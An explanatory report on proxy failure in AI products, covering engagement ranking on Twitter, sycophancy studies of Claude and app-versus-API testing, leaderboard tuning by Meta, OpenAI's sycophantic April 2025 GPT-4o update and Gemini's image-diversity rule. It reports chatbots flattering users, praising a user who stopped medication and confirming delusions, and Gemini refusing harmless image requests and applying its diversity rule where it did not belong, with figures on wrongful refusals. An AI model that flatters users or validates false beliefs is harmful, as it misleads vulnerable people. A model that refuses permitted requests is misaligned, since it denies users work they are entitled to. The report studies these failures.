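A study of Twitter did ask users which tweets they wanted to see. In early 2023, the platform's ranking model chose tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or looking at it for at least two minutes. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected the first ten tweets this model would have shown each of 806 American users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it.

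Twitter's A/B tests had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform. Yet participants rated the tweets it chose only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the most recent tweets, and they rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower. The chosen tweets also expressed more anger and hostility towards political opponents. Engagement was therefore a weak guide to what users said they wanted overall, and it was misleading for political tweets.

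Milli and colleagues then ranked the same tweets by what each person said they wanted. This feed was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Stated preferences are therefore also a flawed proxy if the goal includes giving readers a fair picture of their opponents.

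The study randomised the order of tweets but did not assign people to use one feed or the other, so it cannot show how using either feed for months would affect them. Its participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. It is still better evidence about engagement than Meta's A/B tests, because it measured how engagement relates to something else users care about.

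### Approval in conversations with Claude

Anthropic has looked for a similar gap between approval and benefit in a general-purpose chatbot. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", which a conversation has if it could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not their own, or act against their values. They measured the potential for harm because a transcript seldom shows what a user went on to believe or do.

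A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of the three kinds of potential. For false beliefs, the rating was mild if the chatbot let a minor factual error pass, moderate if it validated a questionable belief, and severe if it confirmed a delusion. For value judgements, it was severe if the user systematically left moral judgements to the chatbot, and for actions, if the user let the chatbot make many decisions in different areas of life.

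Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software. When a conversation risked creating false beliefs, the most common reason was sycophantic validation, usually of something the user had asked Claude to confirm, and Claude seldom invented the falsehood itself.

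These rates are approximate. Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95% of test cases, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. If a person rated a conversation mild and the model rated it moderate, the ratings would count as a match, even though many of the study's results depend on the distinction between mild and moderate.

The researchers also analysed over 500,000 other conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This held across subjects, so it is not merely because people rate personal conversations more generously than technical ones.

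Ratings differed when a transcript contained signs that the harm had actually happened. The share of thumbs-up ratings was well below average when users had acted against their own values or adopted a judgement that was not theirs. Some of these users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then written that it did not sound like them. But the share was above average when users had come to believe something false, presumably because most of them had not noticed.

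The ratings are low partly because the researchers used expressions of regret to help identify these cases. They may still help explain why clicks miss this kind of harm. A user who regrets following advice appears in the data only if they return to the same conversation and say so. In the main sample, the researchers found signs of regretted or otherwise misaligned actions in 0.018% of conversations.

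The comparison also cannot show that the flagged answers caused the higher ratings. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer, and people who want validation may be easier to please. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models may have contributed to this rise, but users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or vulnerable users may have begun to rate it more often.

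A company's reward model does not necessarily favour disempowering answers, even if thumbs-up clicks do. The researchers tested this with a reward model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers. They generated 3,600 conversations and kept the 360 most likely to produce disempowering replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and the reward model picked the best from samples of different sizes. The share of disempowering replies among those picked changed little as the samples grew.

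The reward model therefore neither amplified nor corrected the preference found in users' clicks. The AI that graded the replies was inconsistent, which may have hidden a small effect. Choosing among 32 replies is also much weaker optimisation than reinforcement learning. In the earlier experiments on Claude 2, choosing among 32 replies reduced some kinds of sycophancy that reinforcement learning increased.

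### Public leaderboards

Companies also optimise for the votes of people who are not necessarily their customers. LMArena, the source of the Chatbot Arena votes used in several of the training experiments, lets anyone enter a prompt and vote for one of two replies from unnamed models. The site uses a version of the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the votes into a public ranking.

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an LMArena score of 1417, enough for second place. In its launch announcement, Meta attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which was different from the version it released. LMArena said that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the experimental version for human preference. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes both statements. When LMArena added the released version, it ranked 32nd, below several much older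 models, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* (2025).

Customising a model for voters can evidently change its rank substantially. Part of the advantage came from presentation. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version fell from second to fifth when LMArena statistically adjusted its scores for features such as length and formatting. The remaining advantage could reflect better answers, or other features that voters like, such as friendliness.

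It is less clear that the customisation made the model worse. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the released version 15th of the 101 models it tracked at the time, on an index combining many tests of ability. The experimental version would have to take the same tests to show whether Meta had sacrificed ability to win votes. The case is therefore good evidence that a leaderboard score can mislead customers about the product they will get, but weak evidence of proxy failure.

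Meta had also tried many versions before the launch. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million LMArena votes and other records, and found 27 private Meta variants on the site in a single month. Companies could test such variants without publishing their scores, then release whichever did best, which affects the ranking.

The first is luck. If 27 variants are equally good and each score has a margin of error of 20 points either way, the best score will be about 20 points too high on average. Arena (formerly LMArena) replied that the effect in practice was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it fades as new votes arrive. It said that a larger figure, of over 100 points, came from a simulation with arbitrary assumptions. It also promised that after a company had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark scores as provisional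 until 2,000 new votes had come in. This effect is regressional Goodhart, and fresh votes are the right remedy for it.

Companies also select the variants voters truly like best, and fresh votes do not remove this second effect. Arena considers this selection useful because it helps companies find their best models. That is correct only if voters' choices reflect how well an answer serves them, which more votes of the same kind cannot establish.

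Singh and colleagues argue that companies end up fitting their models to the Arena instead of improving them in general. In their main experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, and the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts drawn from the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objects that an AI judge, not human voters, scores this test. A more basic problem is that a general improvement could also explain a gain on Arena-like prompts. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since Arena runs the leaderboard and several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on it.

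### The same model in an app and through an API

Researchers outside a company usually test its models through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send prompts directly to a model. Most people instead use an app or website, where the company may add hidden instructions, safety filters or memory. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) cite a review of 113 studies of sycophancy, 96% of which mainly used APIs. They tested whether such studies accurately reflect what the public sees.

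The researchers sent the same prompts to four models in both ways, starting a new conversation each time. One set of prompts contained 1,000 conflicts from the *ELEPHANT* test, which checks whether a model sides with both people. Another contained 1,000 posts by people whom Reddit readers had found at fault, and an AI judge decided whether the model softened its criticism.

| Model | Sides with both people, API | Sides with both people, app | Softens criticism, API | Softens criticism, app |
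|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% | 74.8% | 92.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% | 33.1% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% | 39.4% | 60.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% | 40.3% | 45.9% |

The ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini apps sided with both people about twice as often as the same models did through the API, so API tests of these products probably underestimate how much sycophancy users encounter. DeepSeek's app sided with both people only about half as often as its API did.

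The figures for siding with both people are more reliable than those for softened criticism, because they come directly from the models' verdicts. The softened-criticism figures depend on an AI judge that agreed only modestly with human annotators. Among replies on which two annotators agreed, the annotators found softened criticism in 20% and the judge found it in 39%. Softening criticism can also be ordinary politeness.

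Klem and Peters could not identify what causes the differences. They suggest that instructions to be warm may make the apps more agreeable, and that DeepSeek's reversal may partly reflect a greater emphasis on social harmony in China. The second suggestion is weak, since the same Chinese company provides both the app and the API. More simply, DeepSeek's model may tend to answer "not at fault" when it must give a verdict alone, and something in the app may counteract this.

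If an app and an API run the same trained model, the difference between them must come from what the company adds after training, such as written instructions, rather than from training on a proxy. An outsider who finds a chatbot sycophantic therefore cannot tell from its answers alone whether the cause is a reward model, a written instruction, or both.

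## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, an update to GPT‑4o made ChatGPT flatter its users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI gave a short explanation in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and published a longer one on 2 May. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), an article in *The New York Times*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. These accounts give outsiders rare, if partial, information about the reward signals, tests and launch decision behind the failure.

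### From rollout to rollback

The update changed GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI began the rollout on 24 April and finished it the next day. The company expected users to notice little difference, so it published few details.

Complaints began at once. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists more disturbing answers. When a user claimed they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT praised them for "speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully". After an hour of conversation with a different user, the model reportedly insisted on calling that person a divine messenger. People shared these answers because they were striking, so the examples show how bad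 the model's answers could be but not how common such answers were.

OpenAI acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the system prompt, the written instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

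### A new reward that weakened an old one

OpenAI first said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the longer post, it explained that the update had combined several changes, including a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, a change to how the model used its memory of a user, and fresher data. OpenAI believed that together these had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It considered the clicks useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but accepted that they can favour agreeable answers.

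A new signal can weaken an old one without altering it, because training responds to the total reward. This helps explain why each change looked beneficial by itself. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply one point above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the difference 0.4 points towards flattery. If the reference model gives each reply half the time and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.1, the trained model flatters in 0.2% of replies after any one change, 12% after any two, and 88% after all three. A team that tested the changes separately would see almost no flattery.

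OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and parts of it remain unclear. The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. It did not explain how fresher data might have contributed. It is also unclear how new the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback was. The first post describes learning from this feedback as a normal part of how OpenAI shapes its models, while the second describes a reward signal based on it that the update introduced. OpenAI may have used the feedback in some other way before.

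A written instruction may also have contributed. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who wrote on X that the update had launched with a system message "that had unintended behavior effects". OpenAI's longer post does not list this among the causes. The change to the system prompt on Sunday night does not show whether the earlier message contributed, because a new instruction can suppress behavior that came from either training or an older instruction.

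### How the update passed review

OpenAI's engineers had created many candidate versions with slightly different training recipes and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that one candidate, known internally as HH, then stood out in A/B tests. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

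Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the reporters that in early 2023 OpenAI began to track how often people used the product, and that some colleagues objected because they did not see why usage should matter. By April 2025, the share of people who returned each day or week had become an important measure of success at the company.

The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because OpenAI judged the results partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which it had also used in training. If people click thumbs-up on flattery, training on clicks produces more flattery, and that flattery then improves the test results. A separate measure, such as whether users still thought well of the advice a month later, might have exposed the mistake.

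The update also did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test questions, but none of the tests required before launch measured sycophancy. This was a strange omission, because the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, includes an instruction not to be sycophantic. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but had not made this research part of the launch process.

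Expert testers did notice a problem. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in extravagant language. Three employees said that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI's account is milder. The company wrote that some testers had felt the model was "slightly" off, but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing and that some testers had worried more about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed sycophancy informally but did not use the word in its written test results.

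In either version, OpenAI knew of the testers' doubts and launched HH anyway because users in the trial had liked it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

Many people disliked the update, although test users had preferred it. Those who complained may not have been typical, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe them as the company's most vocal users. Another possible reason is that each person in an A/B test sees only their own conversations and can mistake the praise for a real opinion. After the launch, people compared screenshots and tried out absurd ideas, which made it obvious that the praise meant nothing.

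Average results can also hide serious harm to a small group, as in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. After releasing its next major model, GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. That is about 560,000 people if ChatGPT has 800 million users, but the share is too small to shift an average noticeably.

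### Whether this was proxy failure

A case counts as proxy failure only if it shows that the company optimised an identified proxy, that more optimisation made the target worse, and that removing the proxy removes the fault. The April update only partly meets these conditions.

OpenAI has confirmed that it used thumbs-up clicks as a proxy for user satisfaction in training. It has not published figures showing that flattering answers received more of these clicks than candid answers to the same prompts, but data from Meta and Anthropic on thumbs-up clicks make it plausible that they did.

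The evidence of harm consists mainly of users' complaints and OpenAI's own judgement. Praising people for stopping their medication probably benefits nobody, but the update could have produced some dreadful answers while slightly improving answers for most people. Nobody has published a measure of how it affected users overall. OpenAI also has not released a comparison of models trained with more and less weight on clicks, which would show whether harm increased with optimisation pressure.

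The rollback is weak evidence about the cause because it reversed every change in the update at once, and OpenAI had already altered the system prompt the night before. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams at the company examined what went into HH and concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The teams may have checked this by retraining the model without the clicks, but neither OpenAI nor the reporters describe such a test.

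Even that test might not identify a single cause. In the calculation above, leaving out any one of the three changes cuts flattery from 88% of replies to 12%. An engineer who removed only the clicks, or only the memory change, would conclude that the removed change had caused the failure, and would be right that the failure depended on it.

GG, the late-March version that OpenAI restored, was also sycophantic. Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made the chatbot too sycophantic. If clicks became a reward only with the April update, they cannot explain GG's sycophancy, although they may explain why HH was worse.

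The evidence is stronger for the launch decision than for training. OpenAI has said which measures favoured HH, who had doubts, and that the positive signals from users decided the matter. Choosing the best of a handful of candidates applies little optimisation pressure, but OpenAI had already trained these candidates to win users' approval. It also gave less weight to its testers' warning, which did not come from the proxy. If the company had ignored the A/B results, it would probably not have launched HH over the testers' objections.

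### Whether OpenAI knowingly pursued engagement

A rival explanation is that OpenAI made ChatGPT sycophantic on purpose, to keep people using it. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that the company built GPT-4o "to maximize engagement". The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) calls sycophancy a feature designed to draw users into ever longer conversations. Florida argues that OpenAI benefits through more training data, more expensive subscriptions and a higher market value.

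OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that return visits show that ChatGPT is useful.

There is good evidence that OpenAI wanted people to use ChatGPT more and that this influenced which version it launched, but much less evidence that anyone at the company wanted the model to flatter people. Florida relies largely on what ChatGPT wrote. It cites a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". It also cites the case of Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT persuaded that he had made a great mathematical discovery. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, examined the chat logs and found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

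These figures show that the behaviour was extreme in at least one case, but not that it was deliberate. A model trained on a reward that happened to favour flattery would produce the same transcripts. The ratio of "yes" to "no" is especially weak evidence, because "yes" is often the correct answer.

OpenAI's conduct in April is also evidence against a plan to make the model sycophantic. The company had told its models in writing not to flatter users, and it withdrew HH even though people returned to it more often. But the withdrawal does not prove good intentions, because by then the flattery was damaging the company's reputation.

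A company can choose its proxy for commercial reasons without intending the results of optimising it. OpenAI had reason to care about daily return because returning users bring in money and because people often return to a product that helps them. If flattery made people more likely to return, choosing the candidate with the best return rate would tend to select a flattering one, even if nobody asked for flattery. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the same thing happens to a company with no interest in profit. A commercial motive can make the problem worse, since a company has less reason to question a measure when improving it is also good for business.

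The defence that the sycophancy was unintended is more convincing for HH than for GG, which OpenAI restored afterwards. OpenAI knew that GG was also sycophantic but did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Some employees had also warned years earlier about training chatbots to keep people coming back.

A joint study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave the company another reason to doubt that more use meant more benefit. The study included a month-long trial with 981 people, in which those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. But this may be because people who are already lonely use chatbots more.

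Yet OpenAI continued to set usage targets. In October 2025, according to four employees, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the newer, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This was a business target rather than a reward signal, and the company could pursue it with better answers as well as warmer ones. But by then it could no longer claim not to know that a version that brought people back more often might serve them badly.

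The lawsuits also cover much more than the April update. HH was fully available for only about three days before the rollback began. One case that Florida cites is that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide earlier in April, before the rollout, after long conversations with ChatGPT. In March, Altman had already received emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had. If sycophancy contributed to these cases, it must have come from earlier versions of GPT-4o, and OpenAI has disclosed much less about how it trained those.

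### New launch rules and the end of GPT-4o

After the rollback, OpenAI changed its rules for launching models. It promised to treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try new versions early, and explain the known limitations of each update.

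Under these rules, the testers' doubts about HH could have stopped the launch. The rules do less to change training. OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, which would be closer to the target but is harder to measure. It did not promise to stop using clicks as a reward. Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that the company had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for independent verification of them.

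GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025. It was less validating and challenged delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the non-profit Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

Some users found GPT-5 cold and wanted GPT-4o back. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes how OpenAI had planned to withdraw the old model at once but, after protests, restored access for paying customers within days. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure probably understates the demand, since most users did not pay and so could not choose it.

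The announcement led to new protests. The hosts of a live podcast with Altman reported thousands of messages about GPT-4o in their chat. Some users tried to build their own copies by training other models on GPT-4o's answers, which they could still get through the API. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that the model left ChatGPT on the planned date and remained available to developers.

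These users were defending GPT-4o in general, not the April 2025 update, which few of them can have used for long. Many had kept using the model for months after OpenAI publicly called one version of it sycophantic, so their preference was more than a momentary reaction to praise. For some, approval may have matched considered satisfaction, while for others it may have come from an attachment they would rather not have formed. The protests cannot show how many people belong to each group.

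OpenAI responded by adding settings for warmth and enthusiasm, and it used feedback from users to shape GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. A setting shows what a user wants better than a click does, because the user chooses it deliberately and can change it later. But OpenAI must still prevent the model from treating a request for warmth as a request for false praise.

### Investigations and lawsuits in 2026

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026. OpenAI responded that it was still improving ChatGPT's training to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*. On 14 October, eight more states filed suits: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia.

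The October suits mainly charge that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, especially for children. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states also cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that the company manipulates users to increase engagement. The eight states have the same lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, so the number of suits adds little to the evidence about OpenAI's intentions.

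OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. It added that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). The average could be that low even if a few used ChatGPT very heavily, as the people described in the lawsuits did.

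Investigators may obtain better evidence than the complaints contain. In June 2026, a coalition of state attorneys general demanded information from OpenAI, which told Bloomberg Law that it was cooperating (*OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026). The coalition includes 42 states, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. New York subpoenaed documents on how OpenAI maintains engagement and on its models' sycophancy, according to Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*. These documents could include the A/B results for HH, the testers' messages and records of any experiments in which OpenAI retrained the model without the clicks.

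## Gemini's images and ChatGPT's goblins: rules applied outside their intended cases

The thumbs-up clicks that OpenAI rewarded in April 2025 could come from any kind of conversation. Other rules and rewards are meant for only some prompts and can do damage when they affect the rest. Google tuned its Gemini app to show a range of people in pictures, and in February 2024 the app drew Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi uniforms. OpenAI rewarded playful language in one optional ChatGPT personality, and its models began to mention goblins to users who had never chosen that personality.

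### The stereotypes that developers wanted to correct

A user who asks for "a photo of a surgeon" doesn't specify the surgeon's sex or skin colour, so the image model fills these in from patterns in its training pictures. The results often match stereotypes more closely than they match real workforces. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022) found that prompts naming an occupation produced larger imbalances of gender and race than American labour statistics show. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023) compared the share of women in generated pictures with their share of the workforce in 43 occupations. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 came within five percentage points for only eight of them, and the open model Stable Diffusion for seven. The correlations with the labour statistics were still 0.84 for DALL-E 2 and 0.87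 for Stable Diffusion, so both models ranked the occupations roughly correctly.

Newer models have not improved steadily. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations with four generations of Stable Diffusion. Face-analysis software classified the people in 77% of the oldest model's pictures as men, compared with 81% for the third generation and 70% for the newest. Women make up 82% of American social workers but 22% of the social workers in the second generation's pictures. The software agreed with a human reviewer on 48 of 50 pictures. That sample is small, but ordinary errors could hardly explain a 60-point gap.

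Safety measures can make the imbalance worse. In *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, OpenAI warned that removing unwanted pictures from the training data can amplify a model's biases. One reason, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), is that women appeared in a disproportionate share of the sexual images the filter removed. The filter for explicit pictures therefore also affected how often the model drew women in ordinary ones.

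### Adding variety by rule

In 2022, OpenAI added a rule outside DALL-E 2's image model to reduce bias. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* says the rule applied when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, as in "firefighter", and that users were then 12 times more likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI did not explain how the rule worked.

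The figure of 12 measures visible variety, which is a proxy for whether users got a picture that suited their request. The condition for applying the rule was also a proxy. Variety makes sense when the user has no particular person in mind, but the rule applied when the prompt didn't mention race or gender. Both conditions are met when a user asks for a picture of a firefighter. A request for a sixteenth-century pope doesn't mention race or gender either, but both are known from the historical record.

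For DALL-E 3, released in October 2023, OpenAI had ChatGPT rewrite users' prompts before passing them to the image model. In an early trial, the people in the pictures had been mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to describe more diverse people when a prompt didn't specify their appearance. Four months before Gemini's failure, OpenAI warned that such rewriting "may alter the meaning of the prompt". Early versions had sometimes added people to scenes or given human features to things that were not human.

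The rewriting also depended on incidental wording. *Rendering misrepresentation* (Baum and Villasenor, 2024) found that DALL-E 3 could turn "a group of rich people" into a longer prompt beginning "A diverse group of elegantly dressed people". Slightly fewer than half of the 20 resulting pictures showed some diversity. Without the words "a group of", the rewritten prompt typically included nothing about diversity, and the pictures showed little of it. All 20 pictures of "a successful person" showed someone who appeared to be a young white man. Besides affecting cases where it did not belong, the same kind of rule could thus miss cases it was meant for.

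### What Gemini drew and what it refused

Google launched Gemini's image feature, which used its Imagen 2 model, at the start of February 2024. Within weeks, users who asked for German soldiers of the Second World War received pictures of Black men and Asian women in Nazi uniform. *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* reports that Gemini showed people of colour when Engadget asked for America's founding fathers and for popes through the ages. When the journalists asked for historically accurate popes, Gemini refused to draw any.

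Gemini also refused some requests because of the ethnicity specified. It would produce a glamour shot of a Chinese, Jewish or South African couple, but not of a white one. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people on 22 February, according to Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation*.

The next day, Google gave two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). First, Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since someone who asks for football players may well want that. This tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Second, the model had become much more cautious over time than Google intended, and treated harmless prompts as sensitive. Raghavan, then a senior vice president, said Google had not wanted Gemini to produce inaccurate historical images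 or refuse to draw any particular group.

### Refusals as a proxy for safety

Over-caution is a predictable result of judging safety only by how rarely a model produces something forbidden, because a model that refuses every request scores perfectly. Developers therefore also need to measure how often the system refuses requests that its rules allow.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports both measures for the image generator that replaced DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT. OpenAI tested the generator first with automatic filters alone, then with the chat model also able to refuse requests.

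| Test prompts | Forbidden output avoided, filters only | Forbidden output avoided, filters and refusals | Wrongful refusal avoided, filters only | Wrongful refusal avoided, filters and refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by outside testers trying to defeat the safeguards | 95.5% | 97.1% | 94.1% | 85.6% |
| Generated by software for the same purpose | 96.9% | 97.5% | 89.9% | 83.0% |
| Based on real-world use | 92.9% | 93.2% | 99.6% | 99.3% |

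On the outside testers' prompts, adding refusals prevented a little more forbidden output but raised the rate of wrongful refusals from 5.9% to 14.4%. A developer who measured only forbidden output would have seen an improvement. On prompts based on real use, neither measure changed much, probably because few of these prompts came close to the limits of what OpenAI allows.

Gemini's refusals were stranger, because a picture of a white couple is nowhere near those limits. Over-caution explains why a model might refuse a request that names an ethnicity, but not why it would refuse the request for one ethnicity and accept it for three others. Google has not explained this difference, or what made the model more cautious over time.

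### What Google disclosed and what outsiders inferred

Google has confirmed that it tuned the feature for variety, but has not confirmed how. Raghavan's statement does not mention rewritten prompts, which many people believe were the cause. Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) gave that explanation in its headline. PhoneArena's *Google’s Gemini AI image tool will be up in no time* reported a claim on X that Gemini added terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary" to prompts before they reached the image model, and noted that this was unconfirmed.

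Some users tried to expose the inserted words by asking for a person holding a sign, without specifying its text. One prompt for a medieval English king reportedly produced a sign that read "black african". If the report is accurate, it is good evidence that something was adding words to that prompt. It does not show how often this happened, or whether Google had also trained the image model to vary the people it drew.

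Other explanations drew on how similar products worked. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted by chavenet (2024) in *If It Ain't Woke, Don't Fix It*, wrote that image systems often add random modifiers to prompts to increase variety, and that Gemini did this far too much and in the wrong places. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* also described Gemini as rewriting prompts, as DALL-E 3 had done.

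Google's word "tuning" could describe either method. It often means further training of a model, but OpenAI also used it for changes to ChatGPT's written instructions. The difference matters because a written instruction is much quicker to correct than a trained habit. Soon after the pause, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said Google hoped to restore the feature within a few weeks. That estimate does not show which method Google had used, since Google had promised extensive testing whatever the cause.

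### Whether this was Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law concerns what happens when someone optimises for a measure, and no public evidence shows that stronger optimisation made Gemini's pictures worse. Google has not released a variety score that rose while accuracy fell, or a comparison of stronger and weaker tuning. A rule that adds variety to every picture of people will produce an inaccurate picture of a pope the first time someone requests one, without prolonged optimisation, so it may be enough to call it a badly specified rule.

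Gemini's image rule was arguably a proxy failure. Google wanted pictures that suited its users' requests, and it used variety in the people shown as a proxy. The proxy matched the goal for football players and dog walkers but not in unusual cases such as popes, as in extremal Goodhart.

The way the rule was selected could also have played a part. Suppose a company tests several versions of such a rule and launches the one whose pictures show the most variety. An exception for historical subjects can only reduce variety, so the company would tend to choose a version without one. OpenAI used visible variety as evidence of success in its figure for DALL-E 2, but nobody outside Google knows how Google chose Gemini's tuning.

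Even if variety was the proxy, using less of it might not have helped. Suppose that 97 of every 100 requests leave open who should appear and three do not. Variety adds one point of satisfaction in each of the 97 cases, and a false picture subtracts 20 points in each of the other three. Applying the rule to every request then gains 37 points, and applying it to a random half gains only 18.5. If a false picture subtracts 40 points, applying the rule to every request loses 23 points and applying it to half loses 11.5. Only the second case is proxy failure, because it is the only one in which less optimisation leaves users better off. In both cases, limiting the rule to the 97 open requests would gain 97 points, so the better remedy is to define more accurately when the rule applies.

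On present evidence, the Gemini incident is better described as a case of a badly specified rule than as a proxy failure, because it does not fully meet any of the three conditions for one. Google stated its aim but not the signal or instruction it used, nobody has published results for different strengths of tuning, and turning off all pictures of people did not isolate the cause.

### How critics and defenders read the incident

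Some critics saw the pictures as the product of deliberate political bias. From the New World's *Google Gemini's Woke Catechism* argues that Google's technical paper shows the company intentionally biasing its models towards a far-left ideology. The Trump administration took a similar view in its July 2025 executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which attacks "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI). The order claims that a major model changed the race or sex of popes, founding fathers and Vikings because its training put "DEI requirements" ahead of accuracy. It doesn't name the model, but TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* connects the claim with Gemini and with Meta's image tool Imagine, which had also drawn Black founding fathers.

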